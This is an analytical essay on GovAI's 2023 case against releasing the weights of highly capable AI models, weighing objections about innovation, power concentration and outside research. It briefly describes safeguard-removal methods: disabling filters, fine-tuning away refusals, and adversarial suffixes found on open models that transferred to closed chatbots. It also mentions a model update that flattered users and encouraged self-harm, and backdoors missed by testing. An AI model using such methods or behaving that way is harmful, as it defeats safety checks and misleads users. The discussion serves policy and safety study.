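# GovAI's 2023 case against open-sourcing highly capable AI models, and the objection that it would cost innovation

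## What the GovAI report argued

A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. In 2023 the companies that build these models disagreed about whether outsiders should be able to download them. Meta (2023) released its language model Llama 2 for download on 18 July, free for research and commercial use. It said this was safer because a generation of developers and researchers could test the model and fix the problems they found. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to GPT-4 and Claude 2 through online services, so customers could use the models but not download them. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, contrasted Meta's release with a prediction by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing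 AI is just not wise".

In September 2023, Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and 21 co-authors published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The paper argues that some coming models may be too dangerous to offer for download, at least at first, and that developers can pursue many of the aims of openness in less risky ways (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). In an interview with Filan (2023), Seger said the debate was polarising fast, with enthusiasts refusing to hear about dangers and opponents refusing to hear about benefits, while governments were already writing policy. The group therefore asked what people want openness for and whether they could get it some other way.

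### What counts as open-source

A language model produces its answers by putting text through a long calculation. The architecture is the code that sets the order of the steps, and the weights are the billions of numbers used in those steps. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model performs well. Nearly all the expense of making a model goes into finding good weights, which can then be stored in a file. For the largest version of Llama 2, that file is about 129 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop.

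Seger and colleagues count a model as open-source if at least its architecture and trained weights are public. The developer can keep the training data secret, along with its own code for running the model, which other programmers can easily replace. Publishing the training code without the weights helps only those who can pay for a training run, which at the time cost $10 million to $100 million for a leading model.

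Unusually, this definition does not depend on the licence. Under Meta's terms, companies with more than 700 million monthly users could not use Llama 2 commercially, and nobody could use its output to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the established definition of open-source software, objected in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* that an open-source licence may not discriminate between users or fields of use. Seger and colleagues accept that Llama 2 fails the traditional definition and set the matter aside. Their concern is misuse, and a licence will not stop someone who plans a serious crime. "Open-weight" has since become the usual term for what they mean.

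The GovAI report uses "highly capable" to describe foundation models that perform well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. It avoids the more common term "frontier model" because the frontier moves. A model that was the most advanced in the world two years ago may now be far behind the newest ones and still have all the capabilities that made it dangerous.

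### The argument

Stripped down, the case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some highly capable models that developers are likely to build soon could enable extreme harm.
2. Open release helps with some risks, but overall it could make the extreme ones worse.
3. Developers have other, less risky ways to pursue the goals of open release.
4. So some of these models should not go out as open-weight models, at least initially.

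The conclusion depends on weighing the risks of open release against the benefits that alternatives could not deliver. A rather dangerous model might still be worth releasing if nothing else could deliver the benefits, while a small added risk would be reason enough to hold back if alternatives delivered all of them. Seger and colleagues take a position between these extremes. They examine three benefits (outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI) and find each real but smaller for highly capable models than for ordinary software. They offer substitutes such as staged release and special access for researchers, which they admit also have shortcomings.

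The GovAI report defines extreme harm as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Its main examples are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also lists mass persuasion and, more speculatively, models that copy themselves or acquire money and computing power without permission. The evidence it could cite in 2023 was mostly early signs, and critics attacked this part of the case first. After tests with biosecurity experts, for example, Anthropic had reported that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work in biology. It called the effect "likely small today" but said it might become serious in two to three years.

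### What changes when the weights are public

A company that serves a model online can add checks, such as filters that inspect each request and answer. These checks are separate programs, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. The safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI had published, was so easy to disable that the company instead removed inappropriate content from the training data for later versions.

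Developers build other safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, can undo that. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models too, but the company can check the training examples first, whereas no one checks what happens on a private machine. Fine-tuning can also add dangerous skills the model lacked, although Seger and colleagues concede that this is harder than removing a filter, since it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and some expertise.

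Later work supports the GovAI report's argument about safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It also says that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that protective techniques can at best make this onerous. Seger co-wrote the paper with a group that included some Stanford researchers who had disputed the case for restriction.

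Public weights can also help people bypass the safeguards of models that are not public. Seger and colleagues cite a July 2023 experiment in which researchers used two open-weight models to generate strings of characters that, when added to a request the models would otherwise refuse, made them comply. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

These risks matter more because a developer cannot take back a release. There is "no 'undo' function", as Seger and colleagues put it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and posted copies elsewhere. A year later, when the sharing site Civitai announced a ban on image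 models that imitate real people, its users organised to save the models, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on another site, Hugging Face. Neither case comes close to extreme harm, but both show that copies of a model can stay available after the original is removed.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

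A developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Even with ordinary open-source software, Seger and colleagues note, the programmers who build on it fail to install updates more often than not, sometimes in breach of the licence. The incentive to update is weaker with models, because a software patch usually makes the program better for the person who installs it, whereas a safety patch to a model often removes an ability. An artist who wants an image generator to draw nudes has a reason to keep the old version, and so does a criminal. Products that other developers have already built on the flawed model also carry the flaw.

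### Attackers and defenders

Meta had already objected in July that publication helps the people who repair faults as well as the people who exploit them. To judge which side it helps more, known as the offence-defence balance, the GovAI authors rely on *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released in stages in 2019. They noticed that people who wanted immediate release were borrowing their arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. They identified five factors that explain this and asked whether those factors hold for AI.

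The table follows two flaws through all five. The first, in a web-server program, lets intruders read private files. The second lets a string of characters make a downloadable chat model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

| Factor | Flaw in the web-server program | Flaw in the downloadable model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual possession: would people get the knowledge without publication? | Probably. Such flaws are fairly easy to find, so publication tells attackers little. | Less likely. With the weights in hand, attackers can search for flaws in ways that an online service would not allow. |
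| Absorption and application: can they use what they get? | Often with little skill, once somebody has written the attack code. | A ready-made string needs no skill. Fine-tuning the model takes about a graduate course in machine learning. |
| Resources for finding solutions: how many more people will work on a defence? | Many programmers can read the code and suggest a repair. | More researchers can join in, but the work is slow and expensive, and many lack the computers to run the largest models. |
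| Availability of effective solutions: does a good repair exist? | Usually. A patch often takes only weeks and closes the hole completely. | Seldom a complete one, partly because nobody understands well enough why the model complies. |
| Difficulty and cost of spreading the solution | Low. Updates install themselves on many machines, and a website's owner can fix it at once. | High. The repair reaches only those who choose to download a new version, and attackers keep the old one. |

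The two columns show how software differs from AI, but a developer has to choose between an open and a closed release of the same model, and some rows matter more than others for that choice. Incomplete repairs are just as much a problem for closed models. A developer who publishes the weights mainly gives up the power to limit what attackers can try and to replace every copy once a repair exists.

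In their 2020 framework, Shevlane and Dafoe disregard the possibility that another group would soon publish the same thing anyway. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt, since otherwise each group could use the others to excuse its own publication. A developer whose rivals have already released similar models may find this rule hard to accept. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider only security. A publication could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth making for the sake of science or economic growth, so the framework cannot settle a release decision alone.

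Seger and colleagues argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have produced it. Public weights make this zone wide because users don't have to pay for training. For Llama-2-70B, the largest Llama 2 model, they put the cost of training at $1.7 million to $3.4 million, based on the roughly 1.7 million hours of processor time Meta reported and a price of $1 to $2 an hour. Running the finished model takes two such processors, which anyone could rent for about $4 an hour together. The price of the training run would pay for roughly fifty to a hundred years of continuous rental, so cost keeps almost nobody from running a published model on a small scale. They offer only a conjecture about how much harm a few hours of use could do, which is that in some fields a handful of answers might be enough, for example one critical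 weakness in the systems that run a country's infrastructure.

Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that open release favours offence more for AI than for software. The balance will vary with the model, the use and the components released, and better defences may change it. Their source, Shevlane and Dafoe, had written in 2020, also tentatively, that publishing AI research would do net damage to security "in a significant fraction of cases". Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that no one can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Seger and colleagues go beyond this, restating it as a claim that the balance will tip further towards offence as models grow more capable. That may well be true, but the argument about social habits does not establish it.

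### The recommendations and the missing line

Five recommendations follow, addressed to developers, standard-setting bodies and governments:

1. Recognise that some highly capable models will be too risky for open release at first. Better safety methods and a more resilient society may make the same models safe to release later.
2. Assess the risks rigorously before deciding. Assessors have to consider what a model could do after someone has removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it, so testers need to be able to fine-tune it themselves.
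3. Consider alternatives to open release. Developers should first be clear about why they want to publish the weights, and then ask whether staged release, access for researchers and auditors, or democratic oversight would serve the purpose with less risk.
4. Work out detailed standards for releasing each component of a model. Weights, code and training data let outsiders do different things, and the authors want open-source communities centrally involved in the work.
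5. Have governments oversee open-weight models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, by means such as liability law, licensing or fines.

The last of these is the most consequential and the least developed. The authors describe what liability and regulation can each do, and point out that only regulation can stop a release before it happens. They decline to recommend a particular mix of the two because they think the right one depends heavily on context. They also grant that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage, and that an industry can capture its regulator.

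The GovAI report does not specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold the weights. It names capabilities that might make a model too dangerous to release openly, including material help in developing biological or chemical weapons, successful cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure, and highly effective manipulation. It also cites figures for what "extreme" might mean, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but these measure the size of a catastrophe, and the report gives no test score or probability that would justify withholding a model. Its rule is that a developer should by default choose another route if it finds that a model poses significant threats and that the benefits of open release do not outweigh them. Two careful developers could apply this rule to the same model and disagree, which is presumably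 one reason the report also calls for shared standards and a government with the power to enforce them.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* makes a weaker claim about the models of 2023 than its reputation suggests. In a footnote to its first recommendation, the paper says it does "not claim that existing models are already too risky" and makes no prediction about the next generation. Earlier, however, it calls it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough for extreme harm. The two statements are compatible if the second is a rule for planning rather than a forecast, though a hurried reader could remember only one of them. The paper summarizes its position as "make open-source decisions with care" and describes sharing models, including open release, as valuable in most cases.

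The report has 22 authors. According to a note on the first page, the group is large enough that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim, and the authors' employers have not endorsed any of the report.

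## The objection that restriction costs innovation and concentrates power

Defenders of open-weight models expect AI to develop as Linux, the core of an operating system, did. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, released its code in the early 1990s for anyone to use and change. Volunteers and companies improved it together, and it came to compete with Windows and macOS, whose owners had far more money. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the comparison in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that developers had told Meta they needed to train a model on their own data, keep that data away from outside companies, pay less to run the model, and avoid depending on a supplier who could change the terms at will.

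People with no stake in Meta share the worry. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in October 2023, a month after the GovAI report, gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Executives from Meta and the French developer Mistral signed it, but so did the journalist Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The statement accepts that people can abuse open models but warns that "rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation can lead to concentrations of power". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, also signed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set GovAI's thesis beside a separate passage in which Ng accused firms that would rather not compete with open source of exaggerating the danger to win licensing rules. Ng wrote that such rules would "dramatically slow down innovation".

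The Mozilla statement gives few reasons for thinking that openness speeds innovation, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives several. People who have the weights can alter a model more thoroughly than a company's online service allows, and can do it on their own machines, so a hospital could adapt a model to its patient records without sending them anywhere. More firms can compete to build products on the model, and if they customise it in different ways, their products are less likely to fail all at once. People other than the developer also get to decide what a model should and shouldn't do.

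Kapoor and colleagues also describe limits to these benefits. The developer of an open model generally can't see how people use it and improve it accordingly, as a company serving a closed model can. When everyone customises a separate copy, use is split across many versions and economies of scale shrink, although new methods of merging models might recover some of the loss. Training remains expensive, and they think open weights are unlikely to reduce the market power of the few companies that sell advanced chips and computing power.

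That last concession weakens the Linux comparison, since a programmer could improve Linux on a home computer. The largest open-weight models are also too big for such machines. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to GZERO Media. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, about eleven times the file for the largest Llama 2. Private use of a model that size is limited to organizations such as companies and universities.

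Smaller models serve local needs that no large company would bother to meet. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. But neither group needs a highly capable model in GovAI's sense, so GovAI's proposal would not restrict the models they use. The objection has force against GovAI if valuable work needs the same models that are dangerous to release, or if a rule meant for those models also restricts harmless ones. Ng feared the second outcome, which is reasonable because the proposal doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be to be restricted.

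### Three kinds of progress

Seger and colleagues anticipated the objection. They reply by distinguishing three kinds of progress that openness might accelerate: integration progress (finding new applications for models), safety progress (research on making AI safe), and capability progress (building more powerful models).

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" grants that openness helps most with integrating models into products. More people can experiment, and a developer who has the weights can adjust a model and test it inside the finished product as often as necessary. But integration doesn't always require the weights. The paper's own example is Duolingo, a language-learning app that built a tutor on ChatGPT, a closed system.

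Seger and colleagues expect openness to contribute much less to progress in capabilities. They cite a projection that the computing needed to train a new model will cost $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years. Free high-quality text might run out, and the leading laboratories already employ much of the talent. Outsiders could still contribute ideas, especially by trying approaches that the laboratories neglect, and open models would help train future specialists. But Seger and colleagues expect the leading laboratories to absorb those ideas and people, so advances at the frontier would come "nearly exclusively" from those laboratories.

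The paper adds that faster capability progress is not clearly a benefit, and that it would count in favour of openness only if openness advanced the good uses of AI more than the risks. This condition is sensible, but it fits poorly with the forecast that open release will barely speed up progress at the frontier. If that forecast is right, open release can't do much harm by speeding up progress either, so critics need to fully answer only one of the two points.

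### What LoRA shows

The GovAI report's one technical example of what open communities have achieved is Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model with less compute. The report appears to be wrong both in crediting LoRA to these communities and in describing it as improving smaller models by "using the outputs of more high-capable models as training data".

Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA freezes a grid W and adds the product of two much thinner grids, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA and training changes only B and A. A typical grid in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold about 98,000. By adapting only some of the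 grids this way, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each customised version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They also cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the results matched or beat full fine-tuning in their tests.

LoRA does not use a stronger model. Training a small model on a stronger model's answers is a separate technique, usually called distillation or imitation. The two are easy to combine, and hobbyists were doing so in early 2023, which may explain the confusion. The GovAI sentence cites QLoRA, a 2023 refinement by academic researchers that compresses the frozen weights further, although the report cites the original LoRA paper elsewhere.

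The mistake is small, but the correct history matters to the argument. LoRA's inventors worked at a large company and tested their method on GPT-3, which nobody could download. This history fits the paper's view of where advances come from better than the paper's own account does. LoRA then made open weights far more useful, because many more people could afford to adapt them. But the method also works with closed weights. A company could store one closed model and a hundred customers' adaptations in about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes.

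### DeepSeek and the forecast

A better test of "nearly exclusively" came from China. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, with a paper explaining the training. The main method, which DeepSeek had published the year before, has the model write several answers to the same question, scores them, and reinforces those that beat the group's average. This saves a good deal of computing because earlier methods needed a second large network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. Alibaba used the method for Qwen3, released that April. Moonshot built its July 2025 model, Kimi K2, around a memory-saving design that DeepSeek had first published with its V2 model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes all of these models in its timeline of major open-weight releases.

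The forecast still holds if taken literally, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are well-funded companies in a leading nation, and OpenAI had shown a reasoning model of this kind months before R1. But Seger and colleagues contrast frontier laboratories with an open-source community that lacks their resources, and DeepSeek fits neither group because it has the computing power and also publishes its weights. What such a laboratory releases can help others with the means to build on it, so openness may advance capability more than Seger and colleagues allowed.

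It is harder to tell how much of the credit belongs to the weights. A rival can learn a training method from a paper alone, though public weights let the rival check that the method produced what the paper describes. Outsiders also can't easily tell what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google took from DeepSeek, because these companies publish little about how they train their models.

The forecast looked even weaker in July 2026, when Kimi K3 reportedly matched the leading American systems. By October, however, closed models held the top eight places on one widely used leaderboard, and open models were a few months behind. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, expects larger gaps. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, he argues that training is moving into fields such as law and health care, where the necessary material is not on the public web and is far harder to replicate.

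### What the substitutes leave out

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" concedes most on integration, so it suggests other ways to achieve it. Plugins connect a closed model to other services, and the developer or an outside auditor can review each plugin before publication. With gated download, the developer gives the weights only to recipients it has vetted. Under a "know-your-customer" rule like those that banks follow, the developer would record each recipient's funding, past activities and intended use. It would also mark each copy of the weights where possible, which should help it trace a leak.

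Seger and colleagues admit that such methods may not make up for every loss. A plugin adds to a model without changing how the model works, and the user's data still passes through the developer's service. The plugin's maker also depends on a company that may become a competitor or lose interest. OpenAI closed its chat plugins, which the report cites, in 2024 after about a year. A government can also cut off access. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government effectively banned Anthropic's most powerful models for several weeks over security concerns.

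Gated download avoids most of these problems for anyone who is approved. But it can't easily reproduce the way Linux grew, with strangers improving the code and passing the result on to other strangers. A teenager with a good idea has no funding or past activities to list on the application. The restriction may also fail. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were on file-sharing networks by early March.

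The loss of price competition may be greater. Once weights are public, any company with suitable computers can sell access to the model, and the sellers undercut one another. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to estimate what this is worth by comparing prices, test scores and usage on OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to many companies' models. According to MIT Sloan, open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on release and cost 87% less to run, yet closed models still handled roughly four-fifths of the traffic. Nagle and Yue calculate that the best reallocation of demand from closed to open models would cut average spending by more than 70%, saving about $25 billion a year worldwide.

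The worldwide figure is doubtful. A Gartner forecast reported by The Daily Upside put a whole year's global spending on running AI models at $23.3 billion, which is less than the estimated saving, so the two figures must measure different things. The calculation also uses test scores to measure usefulness, and customers who pay six times as much may have noticed something that the tests miss. The estimate is also hard to apply to GovAI's proposal, because Nagle and Yue value open models as a whole, while GovAI would hold back only the most dangerous. But the price gap is hard to dismiss. Plugins would not create it, and gated download would do so only if the developer gave the weights to many rival hosts and let them set their own prices.

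### Four senses of democratisation

Many defenders of openness care more about who controls AI than about how fast it progresses. Seger and colleagues agree that there are "very good reasons" to spread influence over AI beyond a few companies. But they object to equating open release with democratisation, a term they divide into four senses.

| Sense | What open release contributes | Where the authors think it falls short |
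| --- | --- | --- |
| Development: who takes part in building AI | The most. Outsiders can study and alter the model. | Few can afford to train one, and the original developer can absorb their best work and hire them. |
| Use: who can use and benefit from AI | People can tailor models to their own needs. | Most people also need a simple interface. For a risky system, a trusted operator could share the results, such as new medicines, without sharing the model. |
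| Profits: who gets the money | Users keep money that they would have paid the developer, and competitors put pressure on large laboratories. | High costs limit that pressure at the frontier. Taxation, or a promise to give away windfall profits, could add to it. |
| Governance: who decides how people build, share and regulate AI | The least. Researchers and programmers gain some influence. | The wider public gains little. |

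"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" suggests governing AI through citizens' assemblies, regulation by democratic governments, and a "golden share" that could outvote all other shares in an AI company, held by a trust whose governing committee represents the public. It also points out that a company usually decides alone whether to publish a model. Meta's later decisions are an example. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analysis firm, notes that Meta went from the open-weight Llama to a closed model, Muse Spark, then promised to open it but had not done so by early September 2026. Llama's users had no say in these decisions, though they could keep the copies they had.

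Those copies are more valuable than the GovAI scheme implies. Open release lets people escape a company's decisions even when they can't influence them, and sometimes that is all they can hope for. Citizens' assemblies and golden shares depend on a cooperative company or a democratic government. A dissident can use a downloaded model without asking the state or reporting to a company, and none of GovAI's alternatives offers that. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in December 2026, goes further and presents open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, which is surely too strong.

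However, the market is still concentrated after years of open releases. Three providers account for roughly 88% of American companies' use of AI through online interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author, who works for the AI company Reflection, cites the figure as a reason to invest in open models, but it could equally support GovAI's view that openness alone won't spread control. The figure also excludes models that companies run on their own machines, where open weights matter most.

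Seger later spoke more favourably about openness as a check on concentrated power. In October 2026 MIT Technology Review published *Open models have real benefits. Do they outweigh the risks?*, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised. Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, told the magazine that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. The emphasis is different from that of the GovAI report, which spent most of its discussion of control on the limits of what openness achieves. But this doesn't reverse the 2023 position. The report had already listed wider control as one of three main benefits, and someone can think it the clearest argument for open models while still thinking that some models are too dangerous to release.

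### Commercial interests in 2026

In late July 2026, large technology companies publicly backed open-weight AI in a letter. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) named Anthropic as the industry's clearest public sceptic of open-weight frontier models. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, argued that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems".

Nvidia also has a financial interest in open models. As The Daily Upside explains, customers who get a model free have more money left for hardware. Cheap open models also take revenue that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could otherwise spend on designing their own chips, which would let them buy fewer of Nvidia's. Closed developers have the opposite interest. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate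 their open-source competition". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

Amodei's position is close to GovAI's, and at least one company that publishes weights holds a similar view. Thinking Machines Lab had released two open-weight models when it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which calls safe open models public goods and recommends staged release. Because the company gives models away, its agreement counts for more than that of a company with a product to protect.

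Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further and reversed the innovation objection, calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down. The mechanism that benefits Nvidia could plausibly have this effect, since the companies that fund the most expensive research earn less if customers switch to free models. Nobody in the exchange estimated that effect to compare it with the gains from cheaper access, and Ball's employer would profit if policymakers believed his claim. Scott (2026) criticizes both camps in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, arguing that two industry letters that seemed to contradict each other pointed towards the same future, with corporate power intact.

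## The objection that research and outside oversight need the weights

Withholding a model's weights could slow AI safety research. A company's own staff can look inside a closed model, retrain it and keep old versions for comparison, while outside researchers can do only what the company's online service allows. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, states that many researchers, policymakers and companies are starting to see openness as a benefit to safety rather than a risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey by an international group of experts, partly supports this view, stating that public weights make it easier for researchers to detect flaws but that nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

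Kapoor and colleagues make the scientific case in more detail. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, because an online service returns little more than answers. Others need a model without safeguards. One group used language models to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment exactly also needs the same model, and a downloaded copy stays unchanged even though companies regularly retire old models.

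They list eleven studies that open models made possible. In one, researchers showed that a little fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training. Others developed watermarks for machine-written text, tested ways to stop attackers from extracting sensitive information, and compared the inner workings of language models with measurements of brain activity. The models used in these studies include Meta's first LLaMA, which only approved applicants could download at first, so the list is stronger evidence that outside researchers need the weights than that the weights must be public.

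Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that weights alone are often not enough. Researchers have to compare a model with its training data to learn whether it exaggerates the biases in that data. Without the data, it is also hard to tell whether a model solved a test or had seen the questions in training. Most developers of open models don't publish their data. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that researchers need models trained repeatedly from different random starting points, and copies saved during training, to check that a finding is more than an accident of one training run. A few projects, such as Pythia and OLMo 2, supply some of this material, but most do not.

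The objection about oversight is more about independence than technique. A company that decides who may inspect its model can turn away the inspectors it fears. Once the weights are public, an academic or a journalist can investigate without the company's permission. Kapoor and colleagues point out that outside scrutiny of earlier digital technologies, including by members of groups those technologies harmed, revealed problems that developers had missed.

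### Matching access to the research

Seger and colleagues agree that academic safety research often suffers from a lack of access to large models. But they reply that different kinds of research need different kinds of access, and that developers can provide much of it without publishing anything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, which fit the GovAI reply fairly well.

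| Level of access | What researchers can do | Research that GovAI's reply assigns to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Much evaluation and benchmarking |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on their own data and see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Much alignment research, which tries to make models reflect people's preferences and values |
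| White-box | Also see and change all the internal values, and decide what fine-tuning should reward | Interpretability, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers |

A serious weakness of black-box testing is that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible requests, so they may miss dangerous behaviour. Charnock and colleagues report that such methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular signal. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary requests miss. Seger and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by recommending that risk assessors be able to fine-tune models.

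A company can let alignment researchers fine-tune a model through its online service, but they may not learn enough about the model they are working with. The GovAI report gives the example of a group that wanted to measure what a model gains from training to follow instructions. OpenAI offered both GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version with such training, but the group left this pair out because it could not tell whether the two differed in other ways. The group needed information about how the models were trained, which published weights would not have supplied either.

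Many academics also lack the computers to run the largest models, so Seger and colleagues argue that public weights would help them less than one might expect. Some research needs the largest models because certain abilities appear reliably only in them. Access to a model running on the developer's machines would help these researchers more than weights they can't run. But they could also rent an open model from any company that hosts it, so public weights would still have some value to them.

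### Was interpretability short of large models?

Interpretability research is the hardest case for GovAI because it needs full or nearly full access to a model. Seger and colleagues conceded this, but argued in 2023 that publishing the largest models would not yet help much, because the techniques were not mature enough to be "computationally doable" on them.

At least one technique soon stopped fitting that description. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can recognise as concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates its use on models with billions of weights to mid-2024, less than a year after the GovAI report. One of those models was Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which only Anthropic could study this way because nobody else had the weights.

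Other techniques still fit the 2023 claim. Barez and colleagues describe a trade-off between detail and the amount of computing required. Probes, which test whether a model's activity contains a certain piece of information, need little computing but give coarse results. Circuit discovery, which traces the internal steps behind a behaviour, gives a finer explanation but can require more computing than is practical for a frontier model. Many newer models add to the difficulty by sending each piece of text through a few "experts" chosen from a large set, sometimes 256 or more, which multiplies the possible paths that researchers have to search.

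Outside researchers also often choose small models when far larger ones are free to download. For *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, researchers trained 720 variants of a model with two billion weights. They chose that model for speed and because suitable tools already existed. The experiments in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count characters, used models with two to nine billion weights and a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, the largest open model mentioned earlier, would fill about thirty such cards. Two studies can't represent a whole field, but neither of these needed a company to publish its biggest model.

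Small models are a poor basis for research if the findings don't apply to the large closed ones that most people use. Researchers at Meta tested this. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave eleven open and closed models thousands of passages, each with a yes-or-no question. They measured how strongly a model leaned towards one answer by its log-odds:

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

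Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed, which indicates how much the model had relied on that sentence. Finally, they compared models by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to another model's numbers.

Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.67 for the answers but only 0.40 for the effects of deleting sentences. The models often agreed on an answer without relying on the same parts of the passage. The 0.67 may also overstate how much their answers agreed. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the r² for answers was 0.66 across all questions, but only 0.42 on questions whose true answer was yes and 0.35 on those whose true answer was no. Much of the apparent agreement came from both models getting the answer right.

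The main experiment covers a narrow kind of task, and it leaves out Claude and GPT-5 because their services don't provide probabilities. Still, it means that GovAI can't assume smaller open models are adequate stand-ins for the dangerous ones a developer withholds, and defenders of openness can't assume that studying Llama explains GPT-4o. Outsiders who want to understand a particular closed model need access to it.

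### How the alternatives work

GovAI's main answer for researchers is a research API, an online service that gives approved researchers deeper access than ordinary customers get. The weights stay on the developer's computers, but researchers can fine-tune the model more freely and perhaps inspect its internal values, which in principle could support even white-box work. Charnock and colleagues warn that some internal values could help someone reconstruct part of the model, although they think technical and legal safeguards can probably manage the risk. A developer can also limit the service for commercial reasons, for example by restricting the data researchers may use for fine-tuning. Researchers can exactly replicate earlier results only while the developer keeps the old version running.

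Gated download gives approved researchers their own copy of the weights, so they can run almost any experiment on the model. But a leak is as permanent as open release, and Meta's LLaMA leaked after being shared this way. Seger and colleagues suggest giving weights only to researchers whose work requires them, which would reduce the number of copies that could leak.

In an external audit, a developer lets an outside organisation test the model or check the developer's own tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested it for dangerous capabilities, mostly by trying to provoke bad behaviour. Seger and colleagues admit that developers, who choose their own auditors, could pick an "easy" or "friendly" one. They want governments to consider making audits mandatory for large and potentially dangerous models. Auditors would report to the public or a government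 overseer, and developers would have to respond to the findings.

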